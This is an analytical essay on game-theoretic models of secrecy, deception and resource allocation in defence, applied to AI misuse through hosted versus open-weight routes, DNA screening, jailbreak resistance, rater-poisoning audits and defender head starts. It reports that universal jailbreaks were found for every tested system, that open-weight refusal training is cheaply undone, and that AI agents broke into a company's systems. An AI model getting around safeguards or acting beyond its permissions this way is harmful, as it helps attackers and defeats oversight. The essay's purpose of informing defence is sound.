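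An uneven response isn't always worth hiding. If the medicine worked only against B, the attacker would choose A whether or not they knew about it. If the outside option were worth 90, an attacker who knew about the medicine for A would not attack, since A would yield only 30 and B only 80, while an unaware attacker would still choose A and do 30 units of damage. With these figures, the defender should hide the medicine if the outside option is worth less than 80 and announce it if the outside option is worth between 80 and 100. Above 100, the attacker would not attack in either case.

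The attacker may also suspect that the medicine exists. If the attacker gives this a probability q, the expected damage from A is 100 − 70q, which falls below 80 once q exceeds about 29%. A credible rumour could therefore send the attacker to B. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, made a similar objection to an earlier missile-defence model by Brown and others. In that model, secrecy hides even the defender's options from the attacker, whereas most models assume that the attacker knows the options but not which one the defender chose.

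Secrecy also makes it harder to choose what to buy. Brown and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the analyst chooses a package without considering the response, which the attacker also ignores, and then works out the best response to the resulting attack. But this shortcut would never recommend a vaccine stockpile, because a stockpile helps only in the response.

### Spending that reveals a weakness

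A defender can reveal information through its spending alone. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studied a defender who knows how vulnerable each site is and an attacker who doesn't know but can see the spending. Spending more on a very vulnerable site reduces the loss from an attack there, but may also show the attacker that the site is vulnerable.

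Suppose a successful attack on either of two sites would cause a loss of 100. An attack on site 2 would succeed 65% of the time. Site 1 is either weak, in which case an attack would succeed 80% of the time, or sound, in which case it would succeed 40% of the time, and the attacker thinks these are equally likely. The attacker expects an average loss of 60 from attacking site 1 and so picks site 2, where the average loss is 65. Now suppose site 1 is weak, and the defender sends extra guards who cut the chance of a successful attack there to 70%. If the attacker realises from this that site 1 is weak, it becomes the better target and the average loss rises to 70.

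Powell found that hiding which sites are weak generally matters more than protecting them if an extra unit of spending does no more good at a weak site than at a sound one. The defender should then divide the money the same way however vulnerable the sites are, so that the attacker learns nothing from the division. If extra spending does more good at weak sites, protecting them may matter more than hiding the weakness.

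This is consistent with Bier's result, because the attacker in her model already sees how vulnerable each target is. Powell's defender also lets the attacker see the spending, and hides only the reason for it. A company that found a faulty lock at one plant, for example, might hide the reason by replacing the locks at all its plants at once.

### Bluffing

*Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) models a defender who can disclose the true allocation, disclose a false one or say nothing. As Zhuang and colleagues describe the results, the defender should tell the truth if the attacker knows the defender's costs, the value of the target and how well the defences work, and if honesty costs no more than secrecy or lying. Secrecy or deception can be better if the defender knows some of these things and the attacker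 doesn't.

Zhuang and colleagues extended the model to several rounds. In one of their examples, an attack costs the attacker 8 and success is worth 20. The defender can hire patrols or build a lasting defence. An attack succeeds a third of the time against patrols and, at first, half the time against the lasting defence. Its expected payoff, before its cost, is therefore 6.7 against patrols and 10 against the lasting defence, so at first only patrols deter the attacker.

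The attacker thinks there is a 90% chance that the defender can hire patrols cheaply. If the defender can't, patrols cost 4, while building the lasting defence and lying about it costs 2. A defender who finds patrols expensive therefore builds the lasting defence and claims to have patrols. Since most claims to have patrols are true, the attacker expects to gain 0.9 × 6.7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7 from an attack, which is less than the attack costs, and stays away. The attacker discovers the truth before the next round, but enough of the lasting defence remains by then that the defender can deter an attack without lying.

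The bluff would fail if the attacker thought the claim had more than a 40% chance of being false. It would also be pointless if an attack cost 4, because the attacker would strike despite the bluff, or if it cost 10, because the attacker wouldn't strike even without it. In other examples, defenders who were stronger than average used secrecy to distinguish themselves from weaker ones, so an attacker may learn something even when a defender reveals nothing.

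Zhuang and colleagues found that secrecy and deception were rarely the best strategies in their model, although both are common in practice. They suspected that game theory's assumptions, such as full rationality, partly explained the mismatch. They also searched mainly for strategies without random choices, and expected to find more cases of secrecy and deception if they allowed random choices. On the other hand, the analysis doesn't include the credibility a defender may lose when attackers discover a lie. That loss could seriously harm a defender who relies on honest announcements to deter later attacks.

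### Publishing the odds

The defender can also publish the probability that each target is protected but hide the daily schedule. This works for patrols, air marshals and other mobile defences. For the patrol at sites A and B, the best probabilities kept the average loss to 66.7 whichever site the attacker picked.

Publishing the odds can only help the defender in this example. If the attacker's outside option is worth 70, an attacker who knows the odds does not attack, because attacking either target yields at most 66.7 on average. An attacker who does not know about the patrol expects 100 from A and attacks. If the outside option is worth less than 66.7, the attacker attacks either way and the average loss is the same.

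The defender has to follow the published odds, because anyone who watches long enough can check them. The schedule also has to stay secret until it is too late for the attacker to change plans. For defences that can't move, Zhuang and colleagues suggest that later work study a similar compromise, in which the defender discloses total spending but not how much each target received.

### Signs that the decision was wrong

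If attacks move to a more damaging target soon after an announcement, the announcement probably diverted the attacker there. If attackers arrive with tools or plans tailored to the defence, the announcement may have included too much detail. The defender can usually just say that a checkpoint detects weapons, without saying which ones it misses.

With a hidden defence, the defender should look at the damage as well as the number of attempts. If attackers keep choosing the protected target and do little harm there, secrecy is working as intended, as in the example of the medicine for A. If they still do serious harm, and arrested attackers had never heard of the safeguard, announcing it as a deterrent might be better. If attackers suddenly start avoiding the target, the secret has probably leaked. Small probing attacks may mean that attackers suspect a bluff.

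Large attacks are so rare that the defender may wait years for any of these signs. Red teams could provide some evidence sooner. The defender could give one team only what is already public and another team the proposed announcement as well, then compare the damage their planned attacks would do. This would test whether the announcement helps an attacker determined to strike, but not whether it would deter someone from attacking.

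### What outsiders can find

Hiding a defence also prevents independent experts from finding its faults. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, describe Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja's analysis of US-VISIT, the fingerprint system for catching known terrorists at the border. Wein and Baveja used performance figures for fingerprint readers that a government agency had put on its website. They found that terrorists could exploit the system by reducing the quality of their prints, and that the system would perform better if it took more fingerprints from people with poor prints. The government was adopting a version of this change. Wein and Baveja could not have done the analysis if the government had kept the figures secret.

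Publicity can also put pressure on owners who know about a weakness but don't want to pay to fix it. The owner of a chemical plant would have to repair the plant after an attack but probably wouldn't pay for all the harm to people living nearby, and so has reason to spend too little on security. Shapiro and Siegel report that published government audits of weak security at nuclear power plants helped to overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. Telling only the government may not have the same effect. Legal protection from liability leads companies to disclose more weaknesses to officials but also makes them less likely to fix those weaknesses.

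*Protecting Sensitive Information* argues for restraint in publishing knowledge that terrorists could use but would find much harder, or impossible, to put together themselves. By this standard, a published risk assessment can be dangerous even if every fact in it was already public. In 2003, for example, the doctoral student Sean Gorman used public information to map the US fibre-optic network and find its critical points.

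Shapiro and Siegel weigh the danger against the benefit to defenders, who can use the same information. They favour publishing general information when researchers, companies and officials can find and fix weaknesses faster than terrorists can exploit them. This seems right, but it is hard to predict who will be faster, and publishing does little good if nobody can or will fix the weakness.

Warning defenders before publishing can reduce the risk. Wein and Yifan Liu used mostly public information to identify ways to poison the US milk supply, and briefed officials and the industry months before publishing. The Department of Health and Human Services still tried to block the paper. Shapiro and Siegel argue that the objection made sense only if the department knew that the industry hadn't fixed the weaknesses, which were relatively easy to remedy. Secrecy matters less when a defence works even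 against attackers who understand it. For instance, Wein and Baveja's change to US-VISIT improved the system even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked.

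## Setting up the analysis for AI misuse

Someone planning a biological attack or a cyberattack can now ask an AI model for help and can choose which model to ask. If one model's safeguards lead it to refuse, the attacker might try a different model or carry on without AI, much as some hijackers may have turned to kidnapping after airports installed metal detectors.

The three stages of the model stay the same. In the second, the attacker chooses a harmful aim and a route to it. The aim, such as releasing a pathogen in a city or shutting down a hospital's computers, includes both the target and the weapon. The route is where the attacker gets help.

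An attacker might use a hosted model, which is available only through its provider's service. The provider can refuse requests, monitor conversations and ban users. The attacker might instead use an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers without being monitored. The attacker can also do without AI and rely on search engines, books and their own skill.

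These three routes leave out specialised programs for biological research, such as those that help design proteins. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI of the report of the same name, cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. An analyst who thinks attackers could use these tools should list them as a fourth route.

### Who pays for each defence

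Some defences affect only one route. A provider's refusals, for example, don't affect a model that somebody else runs. Other defences work at a step that every route shares. Companies that make DNA to order can check the order and the customer's identity, whether or not an AI model helped write the order. Patching a software flaw likewise stops attacks that use it, whether a person or an AI model found it.

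| Defence | What it affects | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, monitoring and identity checks | One provider's hosted models | The provider, and honest users who face refusals and checks |
| Removing dangerous training data, or delaying release | One developer's open-weight model | The developer, and people who would have used the model |
| Screening of synthesis orders | Biological attacks that need ordered DNA, by any route | Synthesis companies and their customers, unless a government subsidises it |
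| Software patching | Cyberattacks that use the flaw, by any route | Software makers, and the users who install the patches |
| Detection and medical countermeasures | The damage from an attack, by any route | Mostly governments and health services |

The last row is the defender's response after an attack.

Because different people pay for safeguards, a safeguard can benefit its buyer and do little for everyone else. Suppose two hosted models are equally useful to an attacker, who could do 100 units of damage with either. One provider pays for safeguards that reduce the damage possible with its model to 20. The attacker uses the other model and still does 100. The first provider has avoided some blame, but the public is no safer until the second provider adds similar safeguards. The worst case then falls to whatever the attacker could do with an open-weight model.

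In this example, the first provider's purchase achieves nothing for the public, and the second's is credited with the whole benefit. A rule that covers every provider would avoid this problem. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among four leading hosted models, and argued that an attacker refused by one would probably try others.

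If a rule covers only hosted models, attackers can still use open-weight ones. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones so far. Restricting open-weight models would also hurt defenders, who use them too. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026.

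### A notional example

Published game-theoretic models of AI safeguards include a proposal by Kim and colleagues for allocating limited auditing effort, but a small invented example is enough to show how the routes interact. Suppose a government can require safeguards at every hosted provider, pay for screening, or build up its response capacity, and each costs the same.

The attacker plans a biological attack. Its expected damage is 100 with an unprotected hosted model, 70 with an open-weight model and 40 without AI. Safeguards on all hosted models cut the damage from the hosted route by 80%. Screening cuts the damage from all three routes by 40%, and response capacity cuts it by 25%. When two defences affect the same route, the fractions of damage they leave are multiplied, so screening and response together leave 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of the damage.

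| Purchase | Hosted model | Open-weight model | No AI | Worst case | Worst case if open-weight models match hosted ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 70 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Hosted safeguards | 20 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Screening | 60 | 42 | 24 | 60 | 60 |
| Response | 75 | 52.5 | 30 | 75 | 75 |
| Hosted safeguards and screening | 12 | 42 | 24 | 42 | 60 |
| Hosted safeguards and response | 15 | 52.5 | 30 | 52.5 | 75 |
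| Screening and response | 45 | 31.5 | 18 | 45 | 45 |

If the government has money for only one purchase, it should buy screening. Hosted safeguards have by far the largest effect on any single route, but the attacker can avoid them by downloading an open-weight model and still do 70 units of damage.

If the government has enough money for two measures, it should add hosted safeguards to screening. Screening alone leaves the hosted route at 60 and the open-weight route at 42, so the attacker would still prefer a hosted model. Safeguards remove the hosted option and reduce the worst case by 18. Adding response capacity instead would reduce it by only 15.

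### Changing the assumptions

If open-weight models become as useful to attackers as hosted ones, hosted safeguards no longer reduce the worst case, as the last column shows. The best pair is then screening and response, which leaves a worst case of 45. This pair can become the best choice even while open-weight models are still less useful than hosted ones. Hosted safeguards and screening leave 60% of the damage on the open-weight route, which exceeds 45 once an attack by that route would do more than 75 without safeguards. The example starts at 70, so a small error in that figure could change the second purchase.

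Screening is in the best pair either way, so a government that is unsure about open-weight models could buy screening now and choose the other defence later, as long as neither takes too long to build.

The example also assumes that every attacker will switch. Suppose instead that a share f of attackers will use a hosted model whatever happens, perhaps because they don't know how to run their own. With hosted safeguards, those attackers do 20 units of damage and the rest do 70 with an open-weight model:

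expected damage = 20 × f + 70 × (1 − f) = 70 − 50 × f

Screening leaves damage at 60 for every attacker, because a hosted model is still the best route. Hosted safeguards are therefore the better first purchase if f is more than a fifth. If open-weight models match hosted ones, f has to be more than a half. Estimating how many attackers would really stay requires evidence about their behaviour, which the damage figures don't provide.

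If every attacker switches, increasing the hosted safeguards' cut in damage from 30% to 80% doesn't improve the worst case. Any cut of at least 30% brings the hosted route down to 70 or below, and the attacker then moves to the open-weight model. The extra strength helps only against attackers who stay with the hosted model. With a cut of 50%, hosted safeguards would be the better first purchase only if more than half of attackers stayed.

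So far the attacker has had only one aim, a biological attack. Screening DNA orders affects every route to that attack but does nothing about a cyberattack, whereas a provider can guard its model against both. Suppose the attacker could also launch a cyberattack that does 60 units of damage with a hosted model or 50 with an open-weight one. Screening and a medical response would not reduce the 60 units of damage. Hosted safeguards and screening would leave a worst case of 50, if the safeguards also cut cyber misuse by 80%. Hosted safeguards therefore look better when the attacker has several aims, if they work against all of them.

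### How far behind open-weight models are

The figure of 70 for the open-weight route depends partly on how close those models are to the best hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one index of AI capability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated an average lag of around three months.

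Other estimates are mostly longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China, was about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, and its data suggested that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate would give about eight months.

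For cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute has tested the models directly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the newest leading open-weight model. These ranges overlap, so they don't clearly show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

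None of these figures can be converted directly into damage, because an attack may need one particular skill, and a model that is slightly worse on average may lack that skill completely. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by AISI and CAISI in which the best US models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 20 of 41 tasks, while two leading open-weight models achieved it on none. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the US models had their safeguards off. The open-weight figure might have been no higher than the figure without AI for an attack that needed this skill, and the same as the figure for the US models for an attack that both kinds of model could already help with fully.

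The lag also limits how long hosted safeguards can keep a capability away from attackers. Suppose a new hosted model is the first that can help with some attack. An open-weight model matches it six months later, and screening takes nine months to set up. Without hosted safeguards, attackers can use AI for all nine months before screening begins. If the safeguards work, attackers have only the last three of those months, or the last five if the lag is four months. Hosted safeguards can therefore be worthwhile even if every attacker eventually switches to an open-weight model. A table of damage at a single moment doesn't show this benefit.

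AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer". Developers of open-weight models can lengthen it by holding back their releases. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, delayed publishing the parameters of its GLM-5.3 model because of the cyber risk.

Defenders benefit from the delay only if they use it, and patching can be slow. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The fixes were already public, so they revealed the flaws to attackers. An analyst should therefore count patching as a defence only from the day users install the patch.

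### How far safeguards hold

The example assumes that hosted safeguards cut damage by 80%, but nobody measures safeguards by how much damage they prevent. AISI instead times how long experts posing as attackers take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. By December 2025, AISI had found one for every system it had tested.

Some had become much harder to find. In tests of biological misuse on two models released six months apart, the experts needed 10 minutes for one and more than seven hours for the other. AISI expected a novice to take far longer. The same safeguard could therefore stop most novices but only delay an expert, so the right percentage depends on who is attacking. If 80% of attackers gave up and the rest got everything they wanted, expected damage would fall by 80%. But if those who got through were the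 most skilled, they might account for far more than a fifth of the damage.

The safeguards were also uneven. Some recent hosted models could be broken with simple, widely available methods, and AISI often found safeguards outside biology much easier to get around. An analyst should therefore use a smaller cut for cyberattacks than for biological ones. In the example with both aims, if hosted safeguards did nothing about cyber misuse, combining them with screening would leave a worst case of 60, the same as combining screening with response. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Stronger safeguards seemed to come mainly from the effort companies put into them, so we can't assume that safeguards will get stronger as models become more capable.

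Open-weight models keep few of these protections. Once people can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor or ban users, or withdraw the model. A developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can cheaply undo this training. CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it used for comparison, and noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. The example's assumption that no safeguard a hosted provider buys will affect the open-weight route therefore seems sound.

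One possible exception is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI described early evidence that this can work without making the model worse at harmless tasks, but thought it unclear how precise or effective it would be in practice. If this filtering cut the damage from the open-weight route from 70 to 50, hosted safeguards would leave a worst case of 50 and become the best first purchase. But all developers of capable open-weight models would have to filter their data, for the same reason that all hosted providers need safeguards.

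### A trial of novices in the laboratory

The gap between the AI routes and the route without AI also needs evidence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

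AI access made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on individual tasks. For example, 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, although that difference could have been chance. They also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

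Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was too small to show whether AI helped a lot, a little or not at all. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. They had designed it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish.

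The models in the trial are now a better guide to the open-weight route than to the hosted one. GPT-5, which participants could use for the last two weeks, scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The difference is well within the margin of error, which suggests that anyone can now download a model about as capable as the best in the trial. The missing classifiers also make the trial more like the open-weight route.

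If damage is proportional to the chance of finishing the laboratory work, and an attack without AI does 40 units of damage, the trial's central estimate implies 57 units for the open-weight route. The table shows what the government should buy at different values of the open-weight route's damage.

| Damage by the open-weight route | Compared with no AI | Best single purchase | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
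| 40 to 60 | 1 to 1.5 times | Hosted safeguards | Hosted safeguards and screening |
| 60 to 75 | 1.5 to 1.9 times | Screening | Hosted safeguards and screening |
| 75 to 100 | 1.9 to 2.5 times | Screening | Screening and response |

The trial's central estimate falls in the top row, but its range covers all three rows, so it doesn't determine the order of purchases in the example. It does make a fivefold or tenfold advantage for novices using those models look unlikely.

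The trial also left out much of what a real attack would involve. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and split the work into separate tasks. They warned against using the results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. Participants with more training in using AI might also have done better, although those who used it more in the trial were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

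AISI's studies found larger effects. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. This is consistent with the trial, since writing a plan is different from carrying it out. People in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do laboratory work teaches things that are hard to put into text. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) likewise describes the gap between what AI can compute and what it can carry out in a laboratory as a significant constraint.

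If laboratory work remains the bottleneck, the case for defences at the steps every route shares is stronger. But the trial did not test how well screening works, because nobody in it had to order DNA from a company that might refuse. With the original damage figures, screening is the best first purchase only if it cuts damage by more than 30%. If it cuts damage by less, the attacker could still do more than 70 units of damage with a hosted model, and the government should buy hosted safeguards first.

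## What game-theoretic models of AI safeguards have found

The three-route example was about what a government should buy. AI companies face narrower decisions, such as which work to check, how much to spend on repairs, when to release a model and how to answer a stranger who might be an attacker. In 2026 researchers published game-theoretic studies of each of these decisions. Some of the studies give precise numerical answers, but the inputs are mostly guesses.

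### Where to send the auditors

Kim and colleagues propose using security games, like those behind the airport patrols, to oversee AI systems.

In one version, the targets are the human ratings that a company uses to train its model. Corrupting 1% to 5% of the ratings can noticeably change the model's answers, and the company can't recheck them all. The company sets the odds of an audit, and a dishonest rater decides which ratings to falsify. Raters rarely know the exact odds but may notice whose work gets rechecked. Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the audit policy, since a policy that works against a well-informed attacker will probably work against less informed ones.

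The same approach could divide reviewers among fields such as coding and medicine, or decide which AI model should handle which task. Kim and colleagues let the "attacker" stand for ordinary failures as well as people, which can lead to more harm than necessary. Suppose a missed fault does 100 units of harm in medicine and 60 in coding, and one reviewer catches every fault in whichever field they check that day. Against an attacker, the reviewer should spend 62.5% of days on medicine, like the guard with two targets, for an expected loss of 37.5 units. If faults arise by chance and 90% of them are in coding, the reviewer should always check coding, and the expected loss falls to 10.

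Kim and colleagues ran no experiments, so we don't know how much better such a policy would do than random checks. They also list several obstacles. Someone would have to estimate how much harm each corrupted rating causes, even though raters may collude. Many tasks combine several steps and are hard to divide into separate targets. A company may also learn a model's weaknesses only after people start using it.

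### Finding faults or repairing them

Auditors who find a fault still need somebody to repair it, and both jobs cost money. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study how to divide the budget. The company moves first and buys two things: a rate m of finding faults before attackers do, and a rate μ of repairing them after a break-in. The attacker sees both rates and chooses how much effort, a, to put into searching. If the company finds the fault first, the attacker gets nothing. Otherwise the attacker gains v for each unit of time until the repair:

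attacker's expected gain = (v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c × a

Here r is how quickly a unit of effort finds faults and c is what it costs. The first bit of effort brings in vr/(mμ) per unit, and further effort brings in less. The attacker therefore doesn't search at all if:

m × μ ≥ vr/c

Doubling either rate does as much to reach this threshold as doubling the other, so the company should look for the cheapest mix. But it may not want to reach the threshold. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, both rates start at 1 and the threshold is 4. An extra unit of finding costs 1.5, one of repair costs 2, and a break-in costs the company 8 per unit of time. The last row of the table and the costs are additional calculations from their formulas.

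| Plan | Finding rate | Repair rate | Spending | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss | Spending plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| Lowest total cost | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 33% | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Cheapest full deterrence | 2.31 | 1.73 | 3.43 | 0% | 0 | 3.43 |

The company does best by spending mostly on repair and accepting a one-in-three chance of a break-in. Full deterrence would be worthwhile if a unit of finding cost at most 1, or if a unit of repair cost at most 0.25.

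Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration, not from data on attacks. The preference for repair also depends on the attacker gaining more the longer a fault stays open. That assumption fits someone who wants to keep using a hijacked AI assistant, but not someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions, because the company can't take the instructions back by repairing the fault an hour later. For that kind of misuse, only finding the fault before the attacker does would help.

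The attacker's only alternative in this model is to do nothing, so the calculation leaves out attackers who switch to another company's model.

More defence can also lead the attacker to put in more effort. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, an attacker may at first search harder as the company gets better at finding faults, although break-ins never become more likely. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives another reason to expect more effort. When a company deploys more AI for defence, an attacker's AI has more to wear down, so the attacker gains more from investing in AI.

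Majumdar and Chavan also prove that testers will eventually clear any finite list of faults if they always have some minimum chance of finding each one, every repair works, and no later update undoes it. The time this takes depends heavily on how much each repair covers. Suppose there are 100 faults in ten equal families, and testers come across one of the 100 at random in each round. Clearing the list takes 519 rounds on average if they repair only the fault they find, and 29 if they repair its whole family.

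A company that allows longer conversations or connects its model to more tools keeps adding to the list, so some fault may always remain even if each one is eventually repaired. Later training can also undo old repairs. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping every confirmed attack and testing it again after each update. They would also test harmless requests, so that a filter can't pass by blocking everything.

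### Giving defenders a head start

A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who patch them and those who exploit them. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, treat its release as a three-player game. The laboratory moves first and announces how many weeks defenders will have the model before attackers do. It can also release the model to everyone at once or to nobody. Each week, the defender and the attacker then simultaneously choose one step to take on a few flaws. Each sees the other's progress, and the game between them is zero-sum.

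The defender has more to do than the attacker. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. The attacker must find the flaw, either independently or by working backward from the released patch, and build a working exploit.

Each step has some chance of succeeding each week. A step with a 31% chance takes 1/0.31 = 3.2 weeks on average, and adding up the average times for the steps gives each side's expected time. The next table shows these times, based on Landolt and colleagues' estimates for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview. It leaves out the attacker's option of working from the patch.

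| Who has the newer model | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Everyone | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone speeds up both sides but increases the attacker's lead from 1.5 weeks to 3.1 weeks. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender 1.5 weeks ahead. The full game shows a similar pattern. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a much weaker model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly changed.

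The laboratory wants to reduce those losses but is also worse off for every week of delay. With two flaws, its best choice for Mythos Preview is a head start of 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, compared with 0.34 when it releases the model to everyone. A head start of some length was best in 80% to 95% of random draws, depending on which pair of models Landolt and colleagues compared.

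The case for giving defenders a head start is more convincing than the case for making it 24 weeks long. The best head start falls from 24 weeks to 12 if there is one flaw instead of two, and the model can't handle more than three flaws. Nobody knows what a week of delay costs a laboratory, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values. A head start was best throughout the range they tried for this release, but its best length varied with the assumed cost.

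GPT-5.1 estimated the weekly chances of success from published test results while playing five security experts. The random draws reflect how much the five sets of estimates differed. All five came from the same model using the same evidence, so they could easily share an error, and "80% to 95%" probably overstates how sure we should be.

The assumption that both sides see everything matters less, because it gives the defender an unrealistic advantage whichever way the laboratory releases the model. It is a more serious problem to assume that the attacker has only the old model until the head start ends. Open-weight models may catch up in four to eight months, and 168 days is about five and a half months.

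### Who the delay affects

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption. Skilled attackers may steal a restricted model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign equivalent. In the paper's baseline, they take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, while defenders without access take 1.43 years. Restricting the model then delays many defenders for longer than it delays the most capable attackers. Unskilled attackers, by contrast, may have no other way to get such a model and gain the most from a public release.

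A head start for selected defenders helps only if they put the model to use before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Under Commey's assumptions, the chance of this is:

chance = d/(d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s) × w))

Here d is the average number of times a year defenders would finish, s is the same rate for attackers seeking a substitute, and w is the head start in years. With a head start of 168 days and Commey's figure for attackers, defenders who need three months on average have a 73% chance of finishing in time. The chance falls to 30% if defenders need a year, and to 50% if they still need three months but attackers are four times as fast, so slow defenders are at least as big a problem as fast attackers.

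The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives a reason to expect defenders to be slow. Defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, and attackers don't face this constraint.

Commey compared four policies: permanent control, a head start, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. Each was best for some set of inputs. Choosing a policy with the model therefore requires better estimates of the inputs, but the model does show which inputs to estimate.

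### What happened when defenders went first

Anthropic tried something like a head start for defenders in April 2026, when its Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large US participants with technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

The participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the excluded firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, about two-thirds of the earlier rate of 1.4%. The share fell because the participants disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but much weaker evidence that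 attackers did less harm.

Other companies may have benefited too. Independent researchers who had worked only on the participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They seem to have moved to software where they weren't competing with Mythos Preview.

Mosk's comparison is limited because Anthropic picked the participants, the comparison firms follow different disclosure rules, and the data don't show when users installed the patches. It also can't test Landolt and colleagues' prediction, which compares a head start with an immediate public release, because no such release took place.

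### Advice that both sides can read

A laboratory can give defenders a head start only if it knows who they are, and often it doesn't. A list of the ways into a house is useful to both the owner and a burglar, and an AI model may not be able to tell which of them is asking.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, model this with a defender, an attacker and an AI adviser. The AI gives its advice first, and both sides can read it. They then choose at the same moment in a zero-sum game. Both know the payoffs but can't do all the calculations unaided. Mattsson and colleagues prove that three things can't all be true if the attacker calculates at least as well as the defender:

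- The AI always tells the defender enough to work out the best defence.
- In at least one game, the attacker can't work out the best attack from the advice.
- The AI gives both of them the same advice.

In almost all zero-sum games, it is fairly easy to work out the best attack from the best defence. For example, the guard who protects targets worth 100 and 60 should spend 62.5% of nights at the first. An attacker who knows this only has to find the probability q of attacking the first target that makes the guard's expected loss the same at either target. Solving 60 × (1 − q) = 100 × q gives q = 37.5%. An attacker could solve a game this small without help. In a huge game, the hard part is finding the best defence, which the AI has already done.

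This result is limited because Mattsson and colleagues count the advice as harmful if the attacker learns the best attack, whether or not the damage increases. In the guard example, a defender who follows the advice loses 37.5 on average, even against an attacker who has read it. A defender who had been choosing by coin toss could have lost 50. Public advice can therefore be worth giving even if the attacker reads it.

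The AI can also withhold some information. In another of their examples, one of four facts is true and neither side knows which. Two of the facts would help only the defender, and two only the attacker. If the AI reveals everything, the defender wins half the time, no better than if it reveals nothing. If the AI reveals the truth only when it helps the defender, the defender wins three-quarters of the time. A real AI would have to know whom each fact helps, and the best rule for what to reveal can be extremely hard to compute.

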